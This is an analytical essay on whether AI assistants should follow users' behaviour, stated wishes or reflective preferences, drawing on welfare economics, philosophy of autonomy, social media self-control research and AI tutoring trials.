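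Researchers can rarely check the method against what people choose without a default, because most real decisions have one. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses an exception, an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against Covid-19. When the form had "no appointment" already selected, 34.2% declined the vaccine. When it had vaccination selected, 30.3% declined, and when it had nothing selected, 33.5% did. Goldin and Reck's formula, applied to the first two groups, gives 31.5%. This is only two points below the rate with nothing selected, but it is closer to the rate with vaccination selected. A planner who relied on the formula would have preselected vaccination, although most of the people the default could sway seem to have preferred to decline.

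The paper's own method uses response times. It assumes that people who are nearly indifferent answer slowly, so a default probably swayed those who hesitated before accepting it. The method uses the cut-off time at which two shares add up to 100%: those who declined faster than the cut-off when declining was the default, and those who accepted faster than the cut-off when vaccination was the default. The first share is the estimate, which was 33.8%, almost exactly right. But with only about 200 people in each group, each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the experiment is weak evidence that one method beats the other.

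An assistant could easily record how long its user takes to answer a prompt, but there is no response time to record for a setting the user never opened. Marta's quick approvals would also be hard to interpret, since she might be sure or might not have read the draft.

### When choices conflict

To estimate preferences for the whole population, Goldin and Reck have to infer those of people who follow the default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule that leaves those preferences undetermined. It ranks option A above option B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available. The rule counts her choices under every default and every way of presenting the options, because these can change what she picks without changing what each option gives her.

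In the first version of the example, the rule ranks the two settings for only 20 of the 100 users. It ranks being asked higher for 14 of them and automatic action higher for 6. The other 80 would keep whichever setting was the default, so the rule ranks neither setting above the other for them. They may still prefer one, but their choices can't show whether they do.

The rule never produces a circular ranking, even from circular choices. Suppose a user can approve every email, only those to new contacts, or none. Offered two options at a time, she picks "every" over "new contacts", "new contacts" over "none", and "none" over "every". Offered all three, she picks "every". The rule ranks "every" above "new contacts" and "new contacts" above "none". It does not rank "every" against "none", because she has chosen each when the other was available.

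Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options than this one will sometimes overrule the person, by declaring that an option she chose was worse than one she turned down. Because this rule never overrules her, it offers little guidance when her choices conflict often, which is when an assistant's designers most need it.

They therefore allow an analyst to leave out choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step into traffic coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors wanted to be hit. If Marta left automatic sending on because she thought it applied only to calendar invitations, we could ignore that choice and rely on the ones she made with a correct understanding. The rule ranks options by choices alone, but a statement such as "I didn't realise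 it would email clients" is still useful as evidence that a choice should not count.

Counting occasions is an unreliable way to resolve the remaining conflicts. Marta gave one instruction and approved fifty drafts, but Bernheim and Rangel object that the number of occasions is arbitrary, and here it depends on how often the assistant asks. They add that a person may decide best in a rare situation. Marta may have thought about control more carefully in the five minutes she spent writing her instruction than in the month that followed.

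Asking Marta which of her choices should count does not resolve the conflict either, because her answer would be another choice made in a particular situation. If she says on Sunday that her plan to write the assignment should override whatever she does on Thursday night, she is judging while the work is still days away. Giving that answer priority requires a moral argument for favouring reflective judgments, which cannot be derived from her choices.

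### Predicting one person's choices

An assistant also has to guess what a particular user wants next. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, AI agents given a person's 13 earlier choices matched 74% of her later ones, and agents given her prompt matched 71%. An agent with no information about her matched 65%, because some lotteries appeal to almost everyone, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the AI seems to have used them about as well as economists could.

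When the agent saw two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, it matched only 68% of later choices. Two harder choices were more informative and worked as well as the prompt. Marta's approval of an email that confirms a meeting resembles an easy choice, since nearly anyone would approve it. An assistant would learn much more about her preferences from her response to a draft that offers a difficult client a discount.

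The choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The agent given the choices had a larger advantage for people who showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Such a person might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then take a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances have been divided by four, so the standard theory of rational choice implies that her preference should not change. Ellis and Huang looked for four reversals of this kind. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none, and the gap widened by about 1.5 points with each reversal. This may be because people who show these reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

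Letting users choose which kind of evidence their assistant relies on would not reliably help, because participants picked the more accurate agent about as often as they would have by chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the choices and the prompt. When the two led to different predictions, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt 67% of the time, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The researchers suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that. Whatever the cause, models already differ in how much weight they give to what a user says and what she does, and most users have no way of knowing how their model weighs the two.

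Lai and colleagues compared fixed rules for predicting which of two emails a person would rather have AI help with. Each rule gave a weight to four features of an email, and the researchers tested it on all 750 comparisons that their 50 participants had made:

| Basis for the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender's importance | Routine or novel | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants said mattered | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
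| What their choices suggested | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |

The rule based on choices got 27 more comparisons right than the rule based on statements. It had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers seem to have derived its weights from the same 750 comparisons. A machine-learning model tested only on comparisons it had not seen during training still got 60.5% right, so the choice-based rule's lead probably does not come only from reusing the data.

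The rule based on statements was also at a disadvantage, because it gave urgency a third more weight than effort, although participants ranked urgency only slightly higher on average. Nearly equal weights would have represented their answers better and might have predicted more accurately. Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from usage and not from settings in which users say when they want help. A difference of 3.6 points is weak evidence for that advice, especially when the losing rule did not quite represent what people had said.

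People's explanations also depend on when researchers ask for them. When participants explained each choice as they made it, they mentioned urgency in 20% of their explanations. When they explained their choices again at the end, 66% of participants mentioned it. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconstruct their reasons from memory and favour ones that sound professional. But participants also gave almost three times as many reasons in their final answers, which could account for most of the rise.

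### Accuracy and welfare

Both studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what a person later chooses. This is a sensible test of prediction, but it cannot show that behaviour is the better guide to what is good for her. If the same friction or mistakes affect both her earlier and later choices, a system that learned from the earlier ones will score well by reproducing their effects.

Suppose none of the 100 users with an automatic default changes their setting for a month, and two systems predict which setting each user will have at the end of it. One predicts that everyone will keep their current setting, and it is right about all 100. The other predicts that everyone will have the setting they said they wanted in the survey. It is right about only 44 users, made up of the 30 who wanted automatic action and 14 of the 70 who wanted to be asked. In this example, the survey answers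 match every user's actual preference. The system that relies on behaviour scores higher because the test rewards it for predicting that the other 56 people will stay with a setting they would rather not have.

Ellis and Huang's test is much less vulnerable to this problem. Their participants chose between lotteries for real money, with no default to override or setting to find, so their later choices are fairly good evidence of what they wanted at the time. But some participants might regard an Allais reversal as a slip if someone pointed it out. An agent that copied the slip would score higher than one that followed a principle the person had written down and still believed in. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices diverge, for example because she is short-sighted when she acts or wants to make a good impression when she writes.

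Nobody in the email study received a draft, so nobody could find out whether the help was worth having. Participants tended to want AI for the replies that took the most effort. A person may be glad to have written some of those replies herself, as Marta might have been with the message to her partner. Even if a system could predict perfectly that she will ask for help with such messages, its accuracy would not be evidence that the help makes her better off.

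Researchers could instead judge assistants by measuring users' well-being directly, but Bernheim argues that economists face serious conceptual difficulties whether they measure well-being directly or infer it from choices. A more modest improvement would be to test predictions against choices that people make easily and after trying the options. Allcott and colleagues did something similar when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks and then had them choose a search engine again. An assistant's developers could have users try each setting for a month and then choose between them with a single tap. If most users who had left automatic action on for years then chose to be asked first, their earlier behaviour would look like the result of friction or inattention. If most chose automatic action, their survey answers would look like a mild preference or a guess about something they had not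 tried.

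## Why defer to what people do?

Even if Marta's assistant could predict perfectly what she will do next, it would still have to decide whether it should go along with it. Some people argue that it should because behaviour is the best evidence of what is good for people. Others argue that people are entitled to decide for themselves even when they decide badly, a reason that would still apply if behaviour were shown to be poor evidence.

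### Choices have consequences

People lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly, but they have to live with the results of their choices. If they take more care when they have something to lose, their choices should be a better guide to what they want than their statements.

However, the effort that influences a choice may have little to do with the options themselves. A user who leaves a setting alone may only be avoiding eight minutes of searching through menus, as in the friction example. Marta's approvals do send emails, but if she has not read them, their contents cannot have influenced her click. Companies can also change what people do without improving what they offer. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes how a platform might learn which emotional states keep people engaged, or make it psychologically hard to leave. Those who favour relying on behaviour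 can reply that these are faults in particular choices, and that researchers can often get better evidence by removing the friction, as Apple's tracking prompt did.

Statements can have consequences too. Ellis and Huang paid their participants partly according to what the AI agents chose for them, so a careless prompt could cost its writer money. Participants therefore had a reason to describe their preferences carefully, but choices still predicted slightly better, apparently because participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. The argument from consequences is therefore strong against a poll answer but much weaker against an instruction that an assistant will act on, such as Marta's.

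### What outsiders cannot see

In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) restates the philosopher John Stuart Mill's argument that people know far more about their own lives than any outsider does. When society overrules someone, it relies on general presumptions that may be wrong, and even correct ones are as likely as not to be misapplied to her case. The young, low-paid employees who stayed out of their pension plan, for example, may have known they would soon leave the company.

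Still, a person can know her own circumstances and be wrong about her options, as many Google users were about Bing. AI may also reduce the outsider's disadvantage. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help consumers overcome missing information and biases while leaving the final choice to them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that even these would steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own. It also argues that if people should be free to choose because they know best, their claim to that freedom weakens as AI systems learn more about them.

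An assistant may know more than Marta about the clauses of an insurance contract, but she is likely to know better how much a gap in the cover would worry her. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the British economist Robert Sugden suggests that anyone who wants to correct a person's mistake must be able to get her to acknowledge it as one. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could accept a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. Sunstein also supports fuel-economy rules for cars, because he thinks buyers pay too little attention to running costs even when labels show them. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves believe this. If they don't, he thinks no argument addressed to them has a basis.

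This test would leave some stubborn errors uncorrected, since people often cannot see their own mistakes. It suits an assistant better than a regulator, because an assistant can explain the suspected mistake to the person and ask whether she agrees. But the 50 analysts in the trial usually adopted the agent's view and then regarded the result as their own, so a user's agreement may only show that the assistant was persuasive.

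How far we should trust a chooser's knowledge also depends on the decision. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein concludes that leaving people alone makes a great deal of sense when they differ from one another, are well informed and are free from biases. When nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for a mandate is stronger.

### Who speaks for the better self?

Sunstein defines paternalism as trying to change people's choices for their own good because one doubts that those choices will serve their welfare. One objection is that it gives the paternalist too much power. Anyone who overrides Marta's choice by appealing to what she would want on reflection has to say what that is, and nobody can check the answer because her reflective preference can't be observed. If the person overriding her also gains from the answer, abuse is likely. For example, a software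 company could make it hard to cancel a subscription and say that its customers would regret leaving.

A separate objection is that people are entitled to do as they see fit, at least when they harm nobody else. On this view, overriding a competent adult treats her like a child, even if it makes her better off.

Defenders of "nudges", which change how options are presented but leave all of them open, usually say that people can still choose otherwise. *Power to Nudge* argues that, even so, officials can use nudges to impose their will on citizens. The same worry about power applies to AI assistants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a person's short-term preferences for the sake of their flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. It leaves both questions open, which is a reason for companies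 to be cautious about answering them for their users.

But a company that defers to its users' behaviour has power too, because it decides what they can choose from. The company that started everyone on automatic sending could cite the 86% who kept it in its defence, although most of them wanted something else.

Poor options can also change what people want. Economists and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose an office gives its clerks an AI assistant and no time to write their own letters. After a year, one clerk says she never much liked writing letters, and she has the assistant write all of them. Her statements and her behaviour now agree, so a researcher looking for a gap between them would find nothing wrong.

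Anti-paternalists can answer that adapting is often sensible. A person who moves to a cold city and learns to enjoy skiing has lost nothing. An outsider who dismissed the clerk's contentment would have to judge what she ought to have wanted, and anti-paternalists distrust that kind of judgement. Her employer could instead give her two free hours a week for letters and see what she does after a month or two. If she still hands the letters over, her preference looks less like resignation. This approach improves her options without overriding her choices.

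### Choosing not to choose

In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein notes that many people dislike it when a taxi driver asks which route to take to the airport, because the driver's job is to know the way and answering takes thought. He calls this a small mental tax. An assistant that asks its user to confirm every meeting time demands the same kind of effort throughout the day.

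Nobody has enough attention to make every decision, so people have to decide which ones to make. *Second-Order Agency* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes this ability from making the decisions themselves. Someone who hands minor decisions to a person or system she trusts, so that she can concentrate on what matters to her, is exercising her autonomy. Anyone who then insists that she choose is overriding a choice she has already made. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". An employer practises it by making new staff pick a health plan before they can start work, if some would rather take a default and the employer believes that choosing is good for them. Sunstein prefers to ask people but let them skip the question and accept the default.

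This is a good argument for respecting an actual decision to delegate. Sunstein also applies it to people who would choose not to choose if asked. That application needs more evidence, because a user's silence about a setting she never noticed does not show what she would have said.

People can also be mistaken in deciding to delegate. Learning to choose well takes effort now and brings benefits later, so people who give too much weight to the present will delegate too readily. Sunstein accepts this, but points out that opponents of paternalism usually respond to people's mistakes by offering better information, not by blocking their choices. To be consistent, they should respond to mistaken delegation the same way. He also suggests that decisions to delegate may be unusually reliable, because most people are overconfident and those who delegate have resisted that tendency.

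The shapes experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues fits this suggestion. Participants delegated in about 29% of rounds, and delegating was the worse deal in roughly one in eleven of those (about 2.5% of all rounds). They kept the choice in the other 71%, and about a third of those decisions were mistakes. But participants could see the advisor's accuracy and fee on the screen. People who delegate to an AI assistant usually have to guess how good it is, and the main harm may be that they slowly lose a skill.

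A series of sensible delegations may also add up to something the person would not have accepted at the start. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people can lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them, or lose autonomy to whoever controls the system that arranges their choices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adds that an AI delegate could follow a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest when she could still take the task back. If Marta lets her assistant handle her accounts for ten years and can no longer read them, she has little ability to use her right to object.

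### Opportunity without consistent preferences

The arguments so far assume that a person has preferences for others to respect. Sugden (2004) drops that assumption in *The opportunity criterion*, proposing to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, even if people's preferences are incoherent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he explains the standard as each person's opportunity, whenever she faces a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences she then wants to act on.

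No assistant can satisfy the circular preferences of the user who was choosing between approving every email, only those to new contacts, and none. But an assistant that offers all three settings gives her more opportunity than one that offers only two of them, whichever she picks that day.

This is an improvement for her only if she regards her future preferences as her own without knowing what they will be. Sugden argues that people often do. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan can see that a larger pension is better without knowing whether she will spend it on a world cruise, on care in old age or on finding homes for stray dogs, and nobody has to judge which of these would be best for her.

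Thoma (2021), *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that the criterion leaves many comparisons open, because it ranks one set of options above another only if the first contains everything in the second and more. If one assistant offers "every email" and "none", and another offers "every email" and "new contacts", the criterion ranks neither above the other. Most competing products differ in this way. Thoma also thinks that economists can keep judging outcomes without becoming paternalists, provided they disregard only choices that are clear mistakes, as Bernheim and Rangel propose. An economist who disregards a choice based on a factual mistake does not have to claim to know the chooser's tastes better than she does.

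Cases in which people want fewer options are harder for Sugden. *Taking psychology seriously*, by Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, argues that his criterion neglects the psychology of agency. Their example is a small German town where a hypermarket opens. In Sugden's adaptation, each resident might wish to stay away because she fears how the shop will change her tastes, but be unable to resist its range and prices. His formal theory gives no value to the chance to restrict one's own future options.

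Sugden replies that such cases are exceptional, and that markets tend to sell people both the constraint and the means of escaping it. A student could tell her assistant never to write her assignments, then open a different one the night before the deadline. Her constraint would hold only if somebody stopped the second assistant from helping. Sugden grants that his criterion may need amending for these cases, and in his later response he calls his doubts about how often people recognise their own self-control problems "perhaps too casual". Some of the best evidence on how common these problems are comes from smartphones.

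### Social media and self-control

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much of people's social media use comes from self-control problems, which they define as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

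Randomly chosen participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes less. This suggests that using the apps now makes people want to use them more later.

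Separately, the researchers randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

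The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect, because a person who scrolls less today also wants to scroll less next month. A model by Allcott and colleagues that includes this habit implies that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, but it is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem.

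These problems are hard to call exceptional when 78% of people limit themselves voluntarily. That figure is probably higher than it would be elsewhere, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. With that much variation, a single rule for everyone would fit many of them badly.

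The model also implies that people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use in advance. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that each platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research in which more than half of social media sessions conflicted with another important goal. Such a session is not always a mistake, since a tired person may be right to take a break.

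Most of this evidence against trusting behaviour comes from what people did. They scrolled for longer than they had planned, but they also chose limits and gave up money to keep them. The study therefore counts only against deferring to choices made at the moment of temptation. Some participants could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait like this lets people decide more calmly while keeping the final say.

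Handing an assignment to an AI assistant is similar, because it saves effort tonight but may lower the student's exam mark. However, the 31% figure covers only a few social media apps and browsers in 2020, and we cannot assume it holds for delegation to AI.

### Which choices deserve deference?

Given these arguments and objections, the default should be to defer to what a person does, and anyone who wants to override her choice needs evidence for doing so. This presumption is strong if she understood her options, could easily have chosen differently and made the same choice again after seeing the results, because an outsider then has little basis for claiming to know better.

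Repeated behaviour is weaker evidence of what someone wants when habit could explain it. The participants whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down on social media were still using it less six weeks after the payments stopped, so what people do this month depends partly on what they did last month. A decision to start scrolling again after a month away is therefore stronger evidence than a hundred evenings of scrolling. Similarly, Marta's fifty approvals would be stronger evidence if she had read a few of the drafts closely and been happy with them.

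The presumption is also weaker if the system that interprets a choice helped to produce it. *Constructive Alignment* warns that judging an assistant only by the preferences people express while using it favours momentary preferences, which those people may later regret. Social media companies could see that people kept scrolling, but the companies' own designs may have been part of the reason. Allcott and colleagues note that in March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

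Suppose 40 of every 100 users would turn on automatic sending unprompted, and the assistant's reminders about the time it saves persuade another 30. The company sees 70 users turn it on and concludes that most people want it. It could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random group of users, of whom only about 40% would turn the feature on. That comparison would not show whether the reminders had informed the other 30 or worn them down. To find out, the company could stop the reminders and let those users choose again after trying both settings.

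## Why defer to what people would endorse on reflection?

The main reason to give weight to what people would endorse on reflection is that they sometimes choose help that defeats their own goals, and an assistant that always deferred to their choices would provide it. Some AI developers already refer to these reflective preferences in their rules on how far users should rely on an assistant. But philosophers disagree about what kind of reflection should count, and an assistant may change the person who does the reflecting.

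Marta's assignment shows where the theories differ. Suppose she planned on Sunday to write it herself, but on Thursday night, tired and behind with her work, she had the assistant write it.

### Desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, begins with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. On Thursday, Marta wants both to hand the assignment over and to write it. If she wants her desire to write to prevail, she has a second-order volition, which Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

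Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not control him. If Marta hands over the assignment while wishing she could resist, she is in a much milder version of his position. If she sees the course as a formality and is happy to save an evening, she has no such conflict. Or she may not care which desire she acts on. Frankfurt called someone who never cares about this a "wanton", and a wanton has no higher-order preference for an assistant to defer to.

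Critics asked why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire needs a source of authority too, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of response. Frankfurt and others look at how a person's attitudes fit together now, while the philosopher Gerald Dworkin and others look at how she came to have them.

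Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, summarises the two conditions that Dworkin's account set for autonomy. A person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and that reflection must be free of influences that make its result alien to her. Suppose Marta is happy to hand over her assignments because the assistant has told her every week that nobody needs to write any more. Her desires no longer conflict, so she meets Frankfurt's test, but she may fail Dworkin's. Vice argues that meeting both of Dworkin's conditions is still not enough for autonomy.

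Dworkin later described autonomy as a capacity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly defines it as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values, revise them, and act on those one endorses. On this view, Marta can hand over an assignment and remain autonomous if she could still examine the habit and drop it.

An assistant cannot simply ask Marta about her second-order desires and trust the answer. In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman cites psychological research suggesting that people lack direct access to their own mental processes. A person who says "I wish I wanted to write" may be describing a desire she has, or one she thinks a good student should have.

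### What a better-informed Marta would want

Other philosophers ask what a person would want with better information and reasoning, instead of looking for higher-order desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts, and a desire is rational if it survives this process. Marta would imagine sitting in the exam unable to start a paragraph, and also another night with four hours' sleep. If she still wanted to hand the assignment over, her wish would be rational by Brandt's standard, even if her teacher disapproved.

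A fully informed Marta, however, would already know everything the course teaches, so she would have no use for the assignment. The American philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an adviser. His test for Marta would be what her informed self would want for her actual self, who still has to learn the material, to want. Railton's example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, although milk would make him feel worse. If the traveller understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

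In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi asked which preferences should count when a society adds up everyone's welfare. He distinguished the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. Marta's tiredness on Thursday is therefore a reason to doubt that her choice shows her true preference, even if she has every fact right. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from the total. If Marta wanted a good mark only to humiliate a classmate, that wish would not count, however long she had reflected on it.

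*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an early application of these ideas to AI. It proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In its simplest example, someone who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI with this information should treat box B as the person's deeper wish.

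Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but he also discussed problems in predicting what one person would want on reflection. The prediction may be uncertain, the person's wishes may still conflict, and the result may be far from anything they would now recognise. "Write the assignment yourself" is close to what Marta said on Sunday. "Leave the course and train as a potter" may be what she would want after ten years of thought, but she would have good reason to object if an assistant acted on it this week. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they did not, so his proposal at least allows for reflection that gives no clear answer.

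### Help that gets in the way of learning

These theories explain how Thursday's choice could be a mistake, but not how often such mistakes happen. Some of the best evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

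The researchers randomly varied the help that classes had during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind these average scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
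|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes probably weren't the main reason for the poor exam results. Most of them were errors of logic, and GPT Base's effect on the exam was not significantly worse for problems where it tended to make such errors in the practice versions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the tool as a crutch. If so, today's far more accurate models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since students would have less reason to check the answers.

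The students misjudged how the help had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. If the researchers had asked the students just after practice whether they endorsed the help, many would probably have said yes. Even a calm, sincere preference can rest on a mistake about what the help has done.

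It is less clear that the students acted against their own goals, because practice and exam both counted towards their final grades. The average student with GPT Base gained 14 points in practice and lost 5 in the exam, which would be a net gain if the two had equal weight. In that case, asking for answers would have helped a student who cared only about marks, but not one who wanted to learn mathematics. Marta is in the same position, and we cannot tell from the experiment how many students were like her. Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that the experiment also covered one subject at one school over a short period.

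A university trial also found harm, but the evidence is much weaker. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90.

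The conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice and test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The Turkish students used GPT Base in a similar way. But homework scores did not improve with the tutor, so its users do not seem to have gained easy marks.

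However, Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor. If all of the harm had been to those students, they would have lost an average of 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average student and one near the bottom of a class of 150. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers the results implausible for this reason. The tutor might have affected other students indirectly, for example by changing how instructors taught. But with only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they graded or ran their courses could also explain much of the result.

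The trial also provides little evidence about tutors that make students think. The software gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with the alternative mode, which guides students towards a solution. Other designs have done better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised exams on paper. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes another study by Liu. Middle-school pupils who regularly used an AI tutor for teacher-set problems did better in mathematics, although they may simply have been more motivated.

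These studies measured grades, scores and participation, not reflective preferences, and a student could reasonably accept a lower mark in exchange for a term of free evenings. In a more direct test, students would use both kinds of tutor, see their exam results with each, and say a week later which they wanted for the next term.

### Is there a rational self to consult?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that removing people's errors would not uncover a stable set of preferences. They say economists who try this imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose wishes a faulty psychology distorts. Psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Someone in a cafeteria may take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Even with perfect information and flawless logic, he might still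 be more tempted by whatever was at the front. If so, he has made no mistake, and correcting mistakes can't reveal his "true" preference.

The same may be true of Marta. She could know the same facts and reason equally well on Sunday and Thursday, but on Thursday care more about the evening ahead of her, which is an example of present bias. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that economists can correct people's preferences without supposing that a rational agent exists inside them. This is convincing for factual errors, since we can tell the Turkish students that they learned less than they thought without any theory of an inner self. But facts alone cannot settle how much a free evening should count against an exam in June, so the objection still applies to that question.

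Reflection may also give several answers. The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory in 1988 on the grounds that a fact can be represented vividly in more than one way, and each may move a person differently. Marta might decide to write the assignment herself after watching a film about a student who fails, but hand it to the assistant after reading a table of pass rates, even if both contain the same information. Defenders of reflection can follow Yudkowsky and rely on it only where different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion. That makes it more trustworthy but less useful, because people most need guidance when reflection leads them to different conclusions.

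People can also agree for bad reasons. If we gave a hundred students an hour to think about it, most would probably say that students should write their own essays, but some would be repeating what respectable people say. Lai and colleagues' participants may have done something similar when they stressed urgency in hindsight. People given more time to think may use it to compose a presentable answer. But people can also hold conventional opinions sincerely. Such an opinion is better evidence if they keep to it in private, after trying the alternative, and when they have to give something up for it.

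Even a sincere and careful judgment can be worse than the behaviour that conflicts with it. In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who firmly believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and unhappy for reasons that count against staying, though she has never put them together. When she leaves, she thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than staying, because it fits Emily's beliefs and desires as a whole better than her judgment that she should stay.

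Marta could be like Emily. If she hands every assignment to the assistant, the course may be wrong for her, and holding her to her Sunday plan would keep her in it. Railton could answer that a fully informed Emily would have understood her unhappiness and told herself to leave. That would defend the theory, but an assistant can only consult the actual Emily, who would tell it to keep her working. Someone who wants to defer to reflection in practice should therefore treat repeated failure to follow a plan as a reason to reconsider it.

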